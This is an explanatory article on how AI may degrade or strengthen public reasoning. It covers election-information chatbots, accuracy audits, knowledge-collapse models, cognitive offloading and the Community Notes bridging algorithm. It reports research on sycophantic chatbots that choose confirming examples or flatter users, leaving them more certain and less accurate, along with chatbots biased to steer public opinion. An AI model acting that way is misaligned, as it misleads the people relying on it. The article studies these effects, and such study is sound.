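# Will AI degrade or strengthen collective reasoning and democratic debate?

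## What the dispute is about, and how people use AI to follow public affairs

People learn most of what they know about public affairs from others. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write some of what people read, help select what reaches them, and answer their questions about it. Since about 2020, researchers, campaigners and technologists have argued over how this will affect collective epistemics, meaning how well a society finds out what is true, spreads it and acts on it.

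Suppose a voter believes that burglary has risen in her city. She almost certainly learned this from other people rather than by counting burglaries. A householder found a broken window and called the police, an officer recorded and classified the offence, and statisticians added up the records and compared the total with last year's. A reporter chose that comparison over others and wrote a story. A friend read the story and told the voter about it over lunch, without the figures. Any of these steps can go wrong. Some victims never call the police. If the police change how they classify offences, the count can rise while the number of break-ins stays the same. The friend may misremember a rise in burglary as a rise in crime generally.

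The voter can check very little of this, so her belief depends largely on whom she trusts. *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, found that only 19% trusted federal information about crime a great deal or quite a bit, while 46% trusted it a little or not at all. A city with excellent statisticians can still reason badly, either because residents don't believe them or because residents do but the city keeps sending patrols to the wrong streets.

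### Where AI enters the chain

AI can now affect nearly every link. At the start, it produces content. A reporter can have a language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to continue and answer it) draft the burglary story, and a candidate can commission a convincing AI-generated video of a break-in that never happened. Further along, AI selects content. Social media companies have long used machine learning to rank posts, and *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes language models as now a primary tool for fact-checking and moderating content on those platforms.

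Search engines such as Google and Bing both select links and write text, often placing an AI summary above the ordinary links. In an August survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 77% of US adults said they come across such summaries at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though Eddy notes that part of the rise may come from people noticing them more. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that Google users who saw a summary in March 2025 clicked through to other websites less often than those who did not. The voter with a question about burglary may well read only the summary.

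A chatbot, a program built on a large language model that converses in ordinary text or speech, can also answer her follow-up questions and give her advice. She might ask which candidate for mayor has the better plan against burglary, and then whom to vote for. The day before the US midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026) reported in an article for the broadcaster NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

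AI also makes it harder to find out what the public thinks. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents among the difficulties, along with synthetic surveys, in which a model answers in place of people.

Scale is part of what is new about using AI to follow public affairs. A popular model that gets a statistic wrong repeats the error to everyone who asks about it, whereas a friend who misremembers it misleads only a few people. But the model's developer can also correct the error for everyone at once.

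### Persuasion and manipulation

Much of the dispute is about AI changing people's beliefs or choices. It can do this through persuasion, which means giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, or through manipulation, which means deceiving them or bypassing their judgment. A chatbot persuades a voter when it lays out ten years of burglary figures, names the source and argues that the rise is small. If it invents a victim or poses as a neighbour, it is manipulating her.

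Persuasion and manipulation differ in method, not in whether the conclusion is true. A speaker can manipulate someone into a true belief or honestly persuade them of a false one. Some cases fall in between. A speaker who cites only the figures that suit her says nothing false, but her listener cannot weigh what she left out. An AI model can also produce twenty claims in the time a person needs to check one, so people can inspect its reasons in principle but not in practice. Researchers who measure how far opinions moved cannot tell from that number alone whether people were persuaded or manipulated.

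### Three positions and a short history

One camp expects AI to degrade public reasoning. It thinks AI makes convincing falsehoods easy to produce, gives whoever controls the best systems a new power over public opinion, and tempts people to let AI do thinking they ought to do themselves.

Others reply that AI also makes checking easier. The same systems could trace a claim to its source, explain a budget or find what opponents agree on, if someone builds them to do so.

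A third group thinks both camps exaggerate, because people seldom change their political views, most pay little attention to politics, and the problems of public debate have older causes. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, does not belong to this group, but his comments lend some support to the last point. Speaking to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, he linked the spread of conspiracy theories to the loss of traditional gatekeepers and said that the president and the administration repeat many falsehoods about elections. He discussed AI as one part of that environment.

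The argument started on internet forums whose members discuss the long-term risks of AI. In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued there that persuasion tools might wreck a society's ability to reason together long before AI could seize power by other means. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, published an essay on the risks from AI persuasion in 2021. The worry reached a general audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, issued public warnings. Experts then predicted that 2024 would bring the "first AI election", with deepfakes (realistic fabricated video, images or sound) flooding voters. Sceptics cite that prediction as a false alarm. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) referred back to it while making a similar case about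 the 2026 midterms.

Proposals to build helpful tools have become more common since 2024, including ones from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, the research organisation Forethought and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Trials of some such tools are now planned. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned test of VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant that uses election data for each voter's district to answer questions about their ballot. The team also plans to compare VoteMate's accuracy and neutrality with those of the leading commercial models.

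### How many people ask AI about politics

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from mid-October 2026. About half of US adults said they use chatbots for something, but only 8%, which is still roughly 20 million people, said they were using them for information about that year's elections.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports such use among 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of older adults. Of those who used chatbots for this purpose, 76% wanted information on candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 65% wanted to learn about candidates' lives and careers. Forty per cent wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for, and the same share asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. The percentages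 for these users are based on only 427 respondents, so the margin of error is almost six points.

The people who wanted help choosing thus make up about 3% of all adults. This is consistent with Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll in which 63% said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide on a candidate.

Records of conversations with chatbots also suggest that people mostly want facts. Jonathan Nagler, who co-directs New York University's Center for Social Media, AI and Politics, examined queries to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and a collection of ChatGPT conversations donated by users. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that between 5 and 18% of the queries in these datasets were political. Users asked factual questions, such as when the election is, much more often than they asked for judgments.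 The range is not directly comparable with Pew's 8%, because Nagler counted queries and Pew counted people. Grok's users and people who donate their chats also may not be representative of the country.

Other surveys give different figures, mostly because they measure different things. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of registered voters said in May that they planned to seek political information from chatbots. This figure measures intentions, and registered voters probably follow politics more closely than adults in general. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports 15%, but for adults who get any kind of news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Sixty-five per cent never do. Hardly anyone turns to a chatbot first when a story breaks. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* cites a Pew poll in which 1%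 did, compared with 36% who turned first to their preferred news organisation.

All these questions leave out people who come across AI without looking for it. AP-NORC asked where respondents go first to check whether a piece of midterm news is true. Four per cent named a chatbot and 37% named an internet search, where most Americans now see AI summaries. The number of chatbot users therefore understates how many voters read AI-written answers about politics, though it is unclear by how much, since Google does not produce a summary for every election query.

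### How accurate the answers on voting are

Kevin Greene, who leads a project on information integrity at Princeton University, audited chatbot answers and AI search summaries about who can vote, and when, where and how. Bode and Groome report that he found the answers were generally accurate about 92 to 95% of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, and some models refused to answer.

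De la Fuente and colleagues found a much lower figure. In June 2026 they asked six chatbots 15 voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and checked the answers against official sources. They rated 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones accurate and complete. Much of the gap with Greene's result probably comes from the choice of states and the marking standard. The ten states had recent rule changes, pending lawsuits or a history of controversy, and a correct answer lost its top mark if it left out a detail such as a deadline. Only 12% of the English answers were outdated or plainly wrong, so about 88% had the core right, which is not far below Greene's range. Omissions still matter, because officials may reject the ballot of a voter who never hears about a required document.

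The choice of chatbot made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers in English 89% of the time, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The ranking is rough, because the researchers asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces instead of the apps that voters use. But Gardner (2026) also describes substantial differences between services, and again a gap between English and Spanish, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, which reports on 151,872 answers from seven AI services.

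States United, an American group that works on election integrity, tested AI answers to common voter questions in *AI and Elections*. CyberScoop reported that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. Fewer than 40% of answers included a link to a state election website, which the group considers the most important measure of usefulness to voters.

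Chatbots have nonetheless improved a good deal. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* published ratings of five models in early 2024. Three of them (Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral) gave inaccurate answers more than 60% of the time, and Claude did so nearly half the time. The questions and raters differed from those of 2026, so the comparison indicates the direction of change but not its size. Current models also handle false premises well. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about topics such as noncitizen voting and vulnerable voting machines, no model affirmed the misleading claim more than 4% of the time in English.

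Voting procedure is the easiest political topic on which to check a chatbot's answers, because official answers exist. Pew's respondents more often asked about candidates' positions and about claims they had come across, and a chatbot that is reliable on polling hours may be much less reliable on those questions.

### What the public expects

Americans lean towards pessimism, but their answers depend on the question. AP-NORC asked whether AI will make "knowing what information about the government is true" easier, harder, or neither. The largest group, 43%, chose neither, while 34% said harder and 22% said easier. For "understanding complicated information or problems", 46% expected AI to make it easier and 22% harder. Many people evidently expect AI to explain things well but don't trust it to be accurate.

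The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found more pessimism. Fifty-one per cent expected AI to have a negative impact on "the accuracy of news and information online" over the next ten years, while 12% expected a positive one. Heavy users of AI were only modestly less likely to expect a negative impact (49%) than people who had not used it in the past month (57%).

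In a Scripps News poll, 43% of voters said that AI campaign advertisements had fooled them (Rafferty, 2026). The figure is hard to interpret, because people who are still fooled cannot report it, and others may wrongly suspect a genuine advertisement.

Even so, distrust of information from AI has eased somewhat. In 2024, 64% of AP-NORC's respondents had little or no confidence that it is reliable and factual. By the summer of 2026, that share had fallen to 49%, although only 9% were very or extremely confident.

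## The case that AI will degrade public reasoning

AI could damage public reasoning through deliberate abuse or without anyone intending it. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* divides the possible harms into these two kinds.

### Unintended and deliberate harm

Several of the harms could occur without anyone intending them. AI may speed up technological change until people can no longer follow events, even with good tools. As AI writes and spreads more content at machine speed, catchy ideas may crowd out true ones. AI can also produce large amounts of plausible but wrong text on subjects where it gives little help in finding the errors. Realistic fabricated images, video and documents make genuine evidence harder to recognise. People may trust a flawed early tool too much and keep using it when better ones appear. Some may end up in information bubbles where AI systems filter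 nearly everything they see. People may also fall into epistemic dependence, relying on AI for thinking until they can no longer do it unaided.

A government, company or party could also use AI to distort public beliefs on purpose. It could mass-produce tailored propaganda, or build a slight bias into a chatbot that millions of people use every day. It could monitor private communications and punish people for what they seem to think, which would discourage others from thinking aloud. Or it could make it harder for people to work out what is happening. For example, a mayor could hide a rise in burglary without lying if his office published thirty readable reports on policing every week and left reporters to find the one table that matters. Forethought adds that much of this could happen without anyone intending it, since a company that trains a model partly to increase its profits may bias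 the answers without noticing. It also thinks that early damage could compound, because people who reason badly are worse at choosing tools that would help them.

Several public figures made parts of this case in 2023. Yuval Noah Harari argued in The Economist that AI had hacked "the operating system of human civilisation", by which he meant language, the medium of laws, money and religion. In their talk *The AI Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology described social media as humanity's first contact with AI and language models as the second. They said humanity had lost the first. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, writing in The Atlantic, compared AI systems that pass as human to counterfeit money. He feared that these "counterfeit people" would destroy the trust citizens need to talk to one another, and he wanted heavy penalties for making them.

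A newer version of the argument concerns expertise. In *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan (2026) borrows "intellectual debt", the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for answers that work although nobody can explain why. Doctors relied on aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked. O'Sullivan thinks AI has made such debt routine. A student's essay or an analyst's report used to be a sign that its author understood the subject, and now it may not be. If he is right, this weakens the whole chain of trust behind a voter's beliefs, because people judge whom to trust partly by such signs.

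*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), whose 30 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, sets out the current version of the case. It describes three mechanisms of decline. The first is persuasion and manipulation, which includes unintended harm from sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. The second is cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. The third is feedback between people and AI systems, which can narrow the ideas that both draw on. The warnings of 2023 relied largely on analogy, but the paper collects empirical evidence for each mechanism. It doesn't treat decline as inevitable, and argues that AI could improve public reasoning to an unprecedented degree but won't do so by default.

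### How a society could come to know less

One of these mechanisms is feedback, in which language models that train on their own output lose variety. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains this loss with a version of the following example. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, then builds a new die whose faces come up exactly as often as they did in those rolls. The ten rolls have about a one-in-six chance of including no 2. If that happens, the new die can never show a 2, and neither can any later die built from its rolls.

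People can look for knowledge that AI leaves out, and *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models when they would choose to. Members of a community can learn by traditional methods, which may turn up anything, or through AI, which costs less but returns answers from near the centre of what is known. What they learn goes into a public pool, and the community forms its beliefs from the 100 most recent contributions. As more people use AI, rare findings drop out of the pool. In the default version of the model, a 20% discount on AI content leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does.

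The Decoder, a news site about AI, quotes an everyday example from Peterson. A user asks a chatbot what causes inflation, and it answers "monetary policy". The answer isn't false, but a user who stops there doesn't hear about energy prices or supply shortages. Peterson's result depends on AI answers staying close to mainstream knowledge and on people undervaluing rarer knowledge. He finds less harm when people know what rarer knowledge is worth, and a chatbot that listed five causes of inflation with sources would not narrow anyone's view in the way he describes.

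*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reaches a more drastic result, even though the AI in its model gives good advice. The model separates general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, from knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can bear. A good investment requires both. People who study a problem for themselves learn about their own case and, in doing so, add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, though they have no private reason to care about that contribution. Once AI supplies good personal advice, they study less and contribute less.

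The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X, which is high when the community's picture of the world is close to the truth. In simplified notation, X changes from one period to the next like this:

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + S) + D

S is the precision that people's own learning adds, and D is how much the world changes, making old knowledge out of date. Suppose that D is 0.1 and X, the precision of the community's knowledge, is 5. Learning must then add 5 each period to keep X steady, because it raises X to 10 and change in the world brings it back to 5 (1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5). If AI advice halves S to 2.5, X falls to 4.3 in the next period and 4.0 in the one after, then settles at about 3.9, so the community knows less than before but its knowledge does not collapse.

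General knowledge can collapse because it is what makes study worthwhile. A patient who knows nothing about disease gains little from examining her own symptoms, so when X falls, people study even less and S falls again. Whether this spiral stops depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues model the burden of an effort e as e^α/α, so a lower α means a stronger response. When knowledge is already scarce, halving X cuts the learning needed to maintain it to about a quarter. If α is 1.5, people halve their effort, which is still more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If α is 1.2, they cut it to less than a fifth, and knowledge dwindles to nothing. The dividing line is 1.25, where a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 4%. Even below that line, a community that starts with plenty of knowledge may keep it as long as the accuracy of AI advice stays below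 a threshold.

The predicted collapse therefore depends on people being extremely quick to stop learning when it benefits them less. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique of the paper and its reception, objects to popular summaries that present collapse as mathematically guaranteed. The basic model also assumes that AI cannot add to general knowledge, which looks weak because Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite AI's contribution to protein science. When they extend the model so that AI generates some new knowledge, the worst case leaves some general knowledge instead of none.

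Other replies concern how people pass knowledge on. Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so no elders teach the young. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes related work in which copying from AI gives a population no lasting benefit unless people can relearn for themselves after a copied answer fails. Investors can often do that because a bad portfolio loses money, but a voter who copies a wrong belief about burglary may never find out that it is wrong.

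A milder conclusion holds for any value of α. Better personal advice reduces what people add to shared knowledge, and something else has to make up the difference. Acemoglu and colleagues see signs of this on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and on Wikipedia, where people read and write fewer articles in areas that ChatGPT covers well. Less activity doesn't necessarily mean less knowledge, though, since many of the questions people no longer post may already have been answered.

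### Many people, one model

Relying on the same few AI models could also lead people to make similar errors. Suppose a voter checks a claim with three sources, each of which is wrong one time in ten, and goes with the majority. If the sources err independently, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time. If all three took the claim from the same AI model, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement makes her more confident than she should be. In the theoretical model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one worsens what a society learns on at least one dimension.

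Most of the evidence that people are becoming more alike comes from their writing, though people can use the same words to express different opinions. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Nataliya Kosmyna's team at the MIT Media Lab found that essays written with ChatGPT resembled one another more than essays written without it. O'Sullivan cites an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts that found an abrupt rise after 2022 in words that language models use unusually often.

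In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, writing with an opinionated language model changed people's own views. If everyone used one such assistant, it would push them all in the same direction, while assistants with different leanings would push their users apart. Yang and colleagues therefore think that feedback loops already make people more alike but could later fragment the public.

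Convergence can improve public reasoning when people converge on the truth. A city where everyone accepts the correct burglary figure reasons better than one where people believe many different wrong figures. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) also defends convergence, on the grounds that AI may connect fields that had little contact before by putting specialised knowledge into a standard form. Competition between models also helps. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) presents a mix of different models as a partial remedy, and the chatbots in the 2026 audits of voting information differed so much in accuracy that they clearly did not all make the same mistakes.

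### What happens when the AI is taken away

The models of knowledge collapse assume that people make less effort when AI helps them. To measure how this affects people's own abilities, researchers have to test them after they lose access to AI, as the best experiments do.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the largest, participants worked through 11 fraction problems. One group could ask GPT-5, which had the solutions ready, and the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI and gave both groups the same three problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of them, compared with 77% in the control group. An earlier run found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but its entry check probably let in weaker participants who had AI to help them.

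The third experiment used reading comprehension, which is closer to what citizens do when they read the news. The former AI users got 76% of the questions right, compared with 89% for the control group. They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the control group, even though there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a sign that people had become less willing to persist. They suggest that once a tool finishes tasks in seconds, unaided work starts to feel harder.

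How people used the AI seems to matter a great deal. In the fractions experiment, participants who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints or explanations may have been more motivated, though the groups had similar pretest scores. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they asked for help.

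Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, so they could not determine whether these effects last even a day. Part of the gap may also come from missed practice, since the control group had just worked through the earlier problems unaided.

Studies of people learning something new find larger negative effects. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) summarises a field experiment in which some high-school students, out of almost a thousand, could ask a tutor based on GPT-4 for anything they liked. Their marks on practice problems were 48% higher, but once they lost the tutor, they did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had it. The review also describes a trial in which 52 software developers learned to use a new programming library. Those with AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it.

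Surveys often link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, but they can't show which causes which, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence. The paper also cites a synthesis by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Several studies in that synthesis found that people performed better with AI but had no advantage once they stopped using it, and sometimes did worse.

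Dependence on AI may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something, which bears more directly on public debate. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, choosing questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors helped, but people with AI still declined far less often than those without it. The study shows how people respond when AI is wrong but doesn't measure how often that happens. If a chatbot were right nine times in ten, answering more questions would usually be an improvement, though the worry is that people wouldn't notice the errors.

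The main reply to these concerns is that people have offloaded mental work for as long as they have had writing, which Plato condemned for that reason. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. It also cites research linking the use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is good evidence that offloading need not cause lasting loss. But students with calculators still had teachers who made them learn arithmetic, and AI can do work that calculators can't, such as reading an article for them.

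*When AI performs, what remains?* draws the more useful distinction, between offloading a task and offloading the practice that builds a skill. An experienced reporter loses little by having AI total a spreadsheet, but a trainee who never learns to question a spreadsheet may not notice when the total is absurd. Rosen (2026), in *Is AI making us dumber?*, reports that tools that guide people instead of answering for them may preserve skills. So far, the experiments give solid evidence of short-term harm to learning and effort, but they don't establish that adults who use chatbots for years become worse at judging political claims.

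### How agreement breeds certainty

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026) demonstrated this with a number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence that fit the true rule.

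The chatbot chose the sequences differently for different groups. Some participants got random ones, such as 14-2-88, which soon rule out a narrow guess. Of these participants, 29.5% found the rule, and confidence in their guesses fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale. Others talked to GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which sequences to pick. Only 5.9% of them found the rule, and their confidence rose by 5 points. They did about as badly as people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. The harm came from the choice of examples and not mainly from flattery, since 11.8% of people whose chatbot was told to praise them found the rule, which is no worse than the result for people with the default chatbot.

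Even a perfectly logical person would be misled by this. Suppose she thinks "up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and the sequence 8-10-12 is ten times as probable under the first rule as under the second. If she believes the chatbot picked the sequence at random from those that obey the true rule, she should now be 91% sure of "up by two", and 99% sure after another such example. But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fitted her guess, so it is no evidence for that guess. Each user grows surer of whatever she guessed, but Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, beliefs end up where they started.

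The same thing could happen to a voter who suspects that burglary rises when police stations close. She asks a chatbot for examples and gets four towns where a station closed and burglary went up. All four may be real, but she never hears about the towns where burglary fell after a closure, or rose without one.

The puzzle is a controlled test, but it only loosely resembles political debate. It took about five minutes, and nobody had a stake in the answer. More people also dropped out of the random-sequence group than out of the others. Other experiments use beliefs that people care about. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic replies left people more convinced they were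 right and less willing to make peace. Batista and Griffiths also cite work by Steve Rathje and colleagues, who found that brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

De la Fuente and colleagues found in an audit that current chatbots seldom affirm well-known falsehoods about elections. That is a strength, but a chatbot can still give users a one-sided selection of true facts.

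A better answer is that developers can make chatbots less sycophantic. When Batista and Griffiths told the same model to pick sequences that contradicted the user's guess, users' confidence fell by 21 points and 14.1% of them found the rule. It is less clear whether companies will want to do this, because Rathje and colleagues found that people rate sycophantic answers as better and are keener to use the chatbot again.

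## The case that AI can strengthen public reasoning

AI could strengthen public reasoning by making claims faster to check. The voter who heard that burglary had risen could trace the claim back through her friend, the news story and the police statistics, but this would take an afternoon and she has other things to do. An AI system might do it in a minute. Forethought expects AI to greatly reduce the time and effort that thinking takes, and to spread knowledge beyond the specialist communities that now hold it. One commenter on its essay thought the main benefit would be in clerical work, such as finding where a claim came from and what evidence it depends on.

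Lukas Finnveden argues in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) that researchers can test AI reasoning in ways they can't test human reasoning, because they control what a model has read. For example, they could train a model only on text written before 2021, ask it about events in 2021, and see which ways of reasoning led it to the right answers.

### Do early choices last?

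Easy checking would be useful whenever it arrived, but Forethought and Finnveden also think it is urgent because they expect early gains to compound, as early damage would. People who already reason well find it easier to recognise better tools. Forethought offers the Scientific Revolution as an example of compounding gains, and cults that cut members off from relatives who doubt the group as an example of compounding damage. Besides the feedback through training data, the first AI systems people use shape what they expect from later ones. Finnveden also gives a political reason to act early, which is that people may agree to trust a method while they don't know which side it will support, but refuse once it has contradicted them.

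Forethought also lists counteracting forces. Distorting people's beliefs takes willing helpers, and worse distortion provokes more opposition. People who lose trust in what they hear find new ways to judge it. Contact with reality and with other communities limits how far beliefs can drift, and some questions are too uncertain for any tool to settle. But Forethought argues that AI weakens most of these forces. Automated labour can replace unwilling helpers, AI changes people's surroundings faster than they adapt, and AI filters may keep outside views away from them.

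This reply shows that a lasting spiral is possible, but a few historical cases of one can't show that it is likely. Chatbots answered questions about voting poorly in 2024 and much better by 2026, so a bad start did not last there. The argument is stronger for subjects where a tool's errors are harder to prove than they are for voting rules. Forethought itself calls much better or much worse reasoning only "decently likely", and the case for building the tools doesn't depend on the spiral.

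### Persuasion that favours the truth

Easy checking would help less if AI could argue equally well for any claim. Finnveden therefore wants developers to aim for asymmetric persuasion, where AI is better at persuading people of true claims than of claims in general. Suppose a chatbot can move listeners 10 points on a 100-point scale towards believing any claim, true or false. Whoever runs it then chooses which way they move. If it can move them 10 points towards true claims but only 2 towards false ones, a debate between two such chatbots will tend to favour the side that is right.

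Giving listeners better grounds for doubt is one way to widen this gap. Finnveden hopes people will learn to discount an AI's bare assertions and to believe claims that come with an argument they can spot-check step by step. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), he also suggests training AI to point out arguments that persuade people equally well whether or not the conclusion is true. A moving story about one frightened householder is such an argument, because it would be just as convincing in a year when burglary fell.

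Asymmetric persuasion measures what people end up believing but doesn't measure how they were persuaded, so a chatbot that lied to people for their own good could score well on it. Finnveden's proposed norms for AI that talks to the public partly address how it persuades people. Companies would publish the principles their systems use to decide what to tell people. Independent evaluators would report how many of a chatbot's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and whether it tells different audiences contradictory things.

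Evaluators could also quiz people on a topic after they had discussed related matters with a chatbot. If those people did systematically worse than others, the chatbot would probably be misleading them, even if every sentence it wrote was true. Unlike a sentence-by-sentence fact-check, this test could catch a chatbot that names only the towns where burglary rose after a police station closed.

Finnveden would also consider a ban on paying a company to make its AI more favourable to the payer. He suggests requiring chatbots funded by political campaigns to cite a source for every claim or take the same position with every user. He is warier of laws against false statements by AI. Such a law might work if it covered only blatant falsehoods and courts applied it reasonably, but a political faction could also use it against its opponents.

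### How Community Notes looks for agreement

One tool of this kind, Community Notes, already runs on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm then uses the ratings to decide which notes everybody sees. It relies on bridging, which means ranking content by the approval of people who usually disagree with each other, instead of by total approval.

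Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm when the feature still had that name. It tries to predict every rating, with "helpful" counting as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i(u) is how lenient rater u is, and i(n) is the quality of note n. The last term multiplies the rater's position on a viewpoint scale, f(u), by the note's position, f(n), which raises the prediction when the two lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without any information about who is on the left or the right. In the 2022 version, Twitter showed a note if i(n) was at least 0.40 and labelled it unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

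Suppose a post claims that burglary has doubled, and people propose two notes for it. Two camps of raters usually disagree about policing, and the algorithm has placed one at +1 and the other at −1. Let μ be 0.3, and let every rater be equally lenient, so i(u) is 0. The first note calls the post typical police scaremongering. All 18 raters from the first camp find it helpful, but neither of the two from the second camp does. The second note links to official figures and explains that the police changed how they count. Ten raters from each camp rate it, and nine in each find it helpful. Both notes have 90% approval, so Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84%, would have passed both.

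For the first note, the predictions should come out at 1 for the first camp and 0 for the second:

0.3 + i(n) + f(n) = 1

0.3 + i(n) − f(n) = 0

The solution is f(n) = 0.5 and i(n) = 0.2. The algorithm attributes most of the note's popularity to its slant, so the note stays hidden. Both camps give the second note an average rating of 0.9, so f(n) = 0 and i(n) = 0.6, and the note appears.

The real calculation is more cautious because it penalises large values, and the penalty on quality is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint. The algorithm therefore explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's quality.

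Two camps can agree on something false, so Wojcik and colleagues also tested how notes affect readers. They showed Twitter users potentially misleading posts with or without a note. In the last wave of this survey, notes that the algorithm rated well made people about 26% less likely to agree with the post. In an earlier wave, which compared methods of choosing notes, the reduction was 41% for bridging and 22% for the 84% rule. Twitter used that wave to pick its algorithm, so chance may have inflated the figure for bridging. In a separate trial on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

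Twitter employees ran these tests, but later research supports their results. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. The main drawback of bridging is that X never shows a true note if one camp refuses to accept it, and this will happen most often on the questions that divide people most.

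### When AI writes the notes

Volunteers take time to write notes, and misleading posts spread in the meantime. Since September 2025, X has let developers connect AI systems that propose notes, while human raters still decide which notes appear. The largest of these systems belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the chatbot Grok. Miller and colleagues, who evaluated the system, were on the company's staff. One model predicts which posts are likely to earn a note, two others research those posts and draft notes, and others reject weak drafts. The system also withdraws notes that get poor early ratings.

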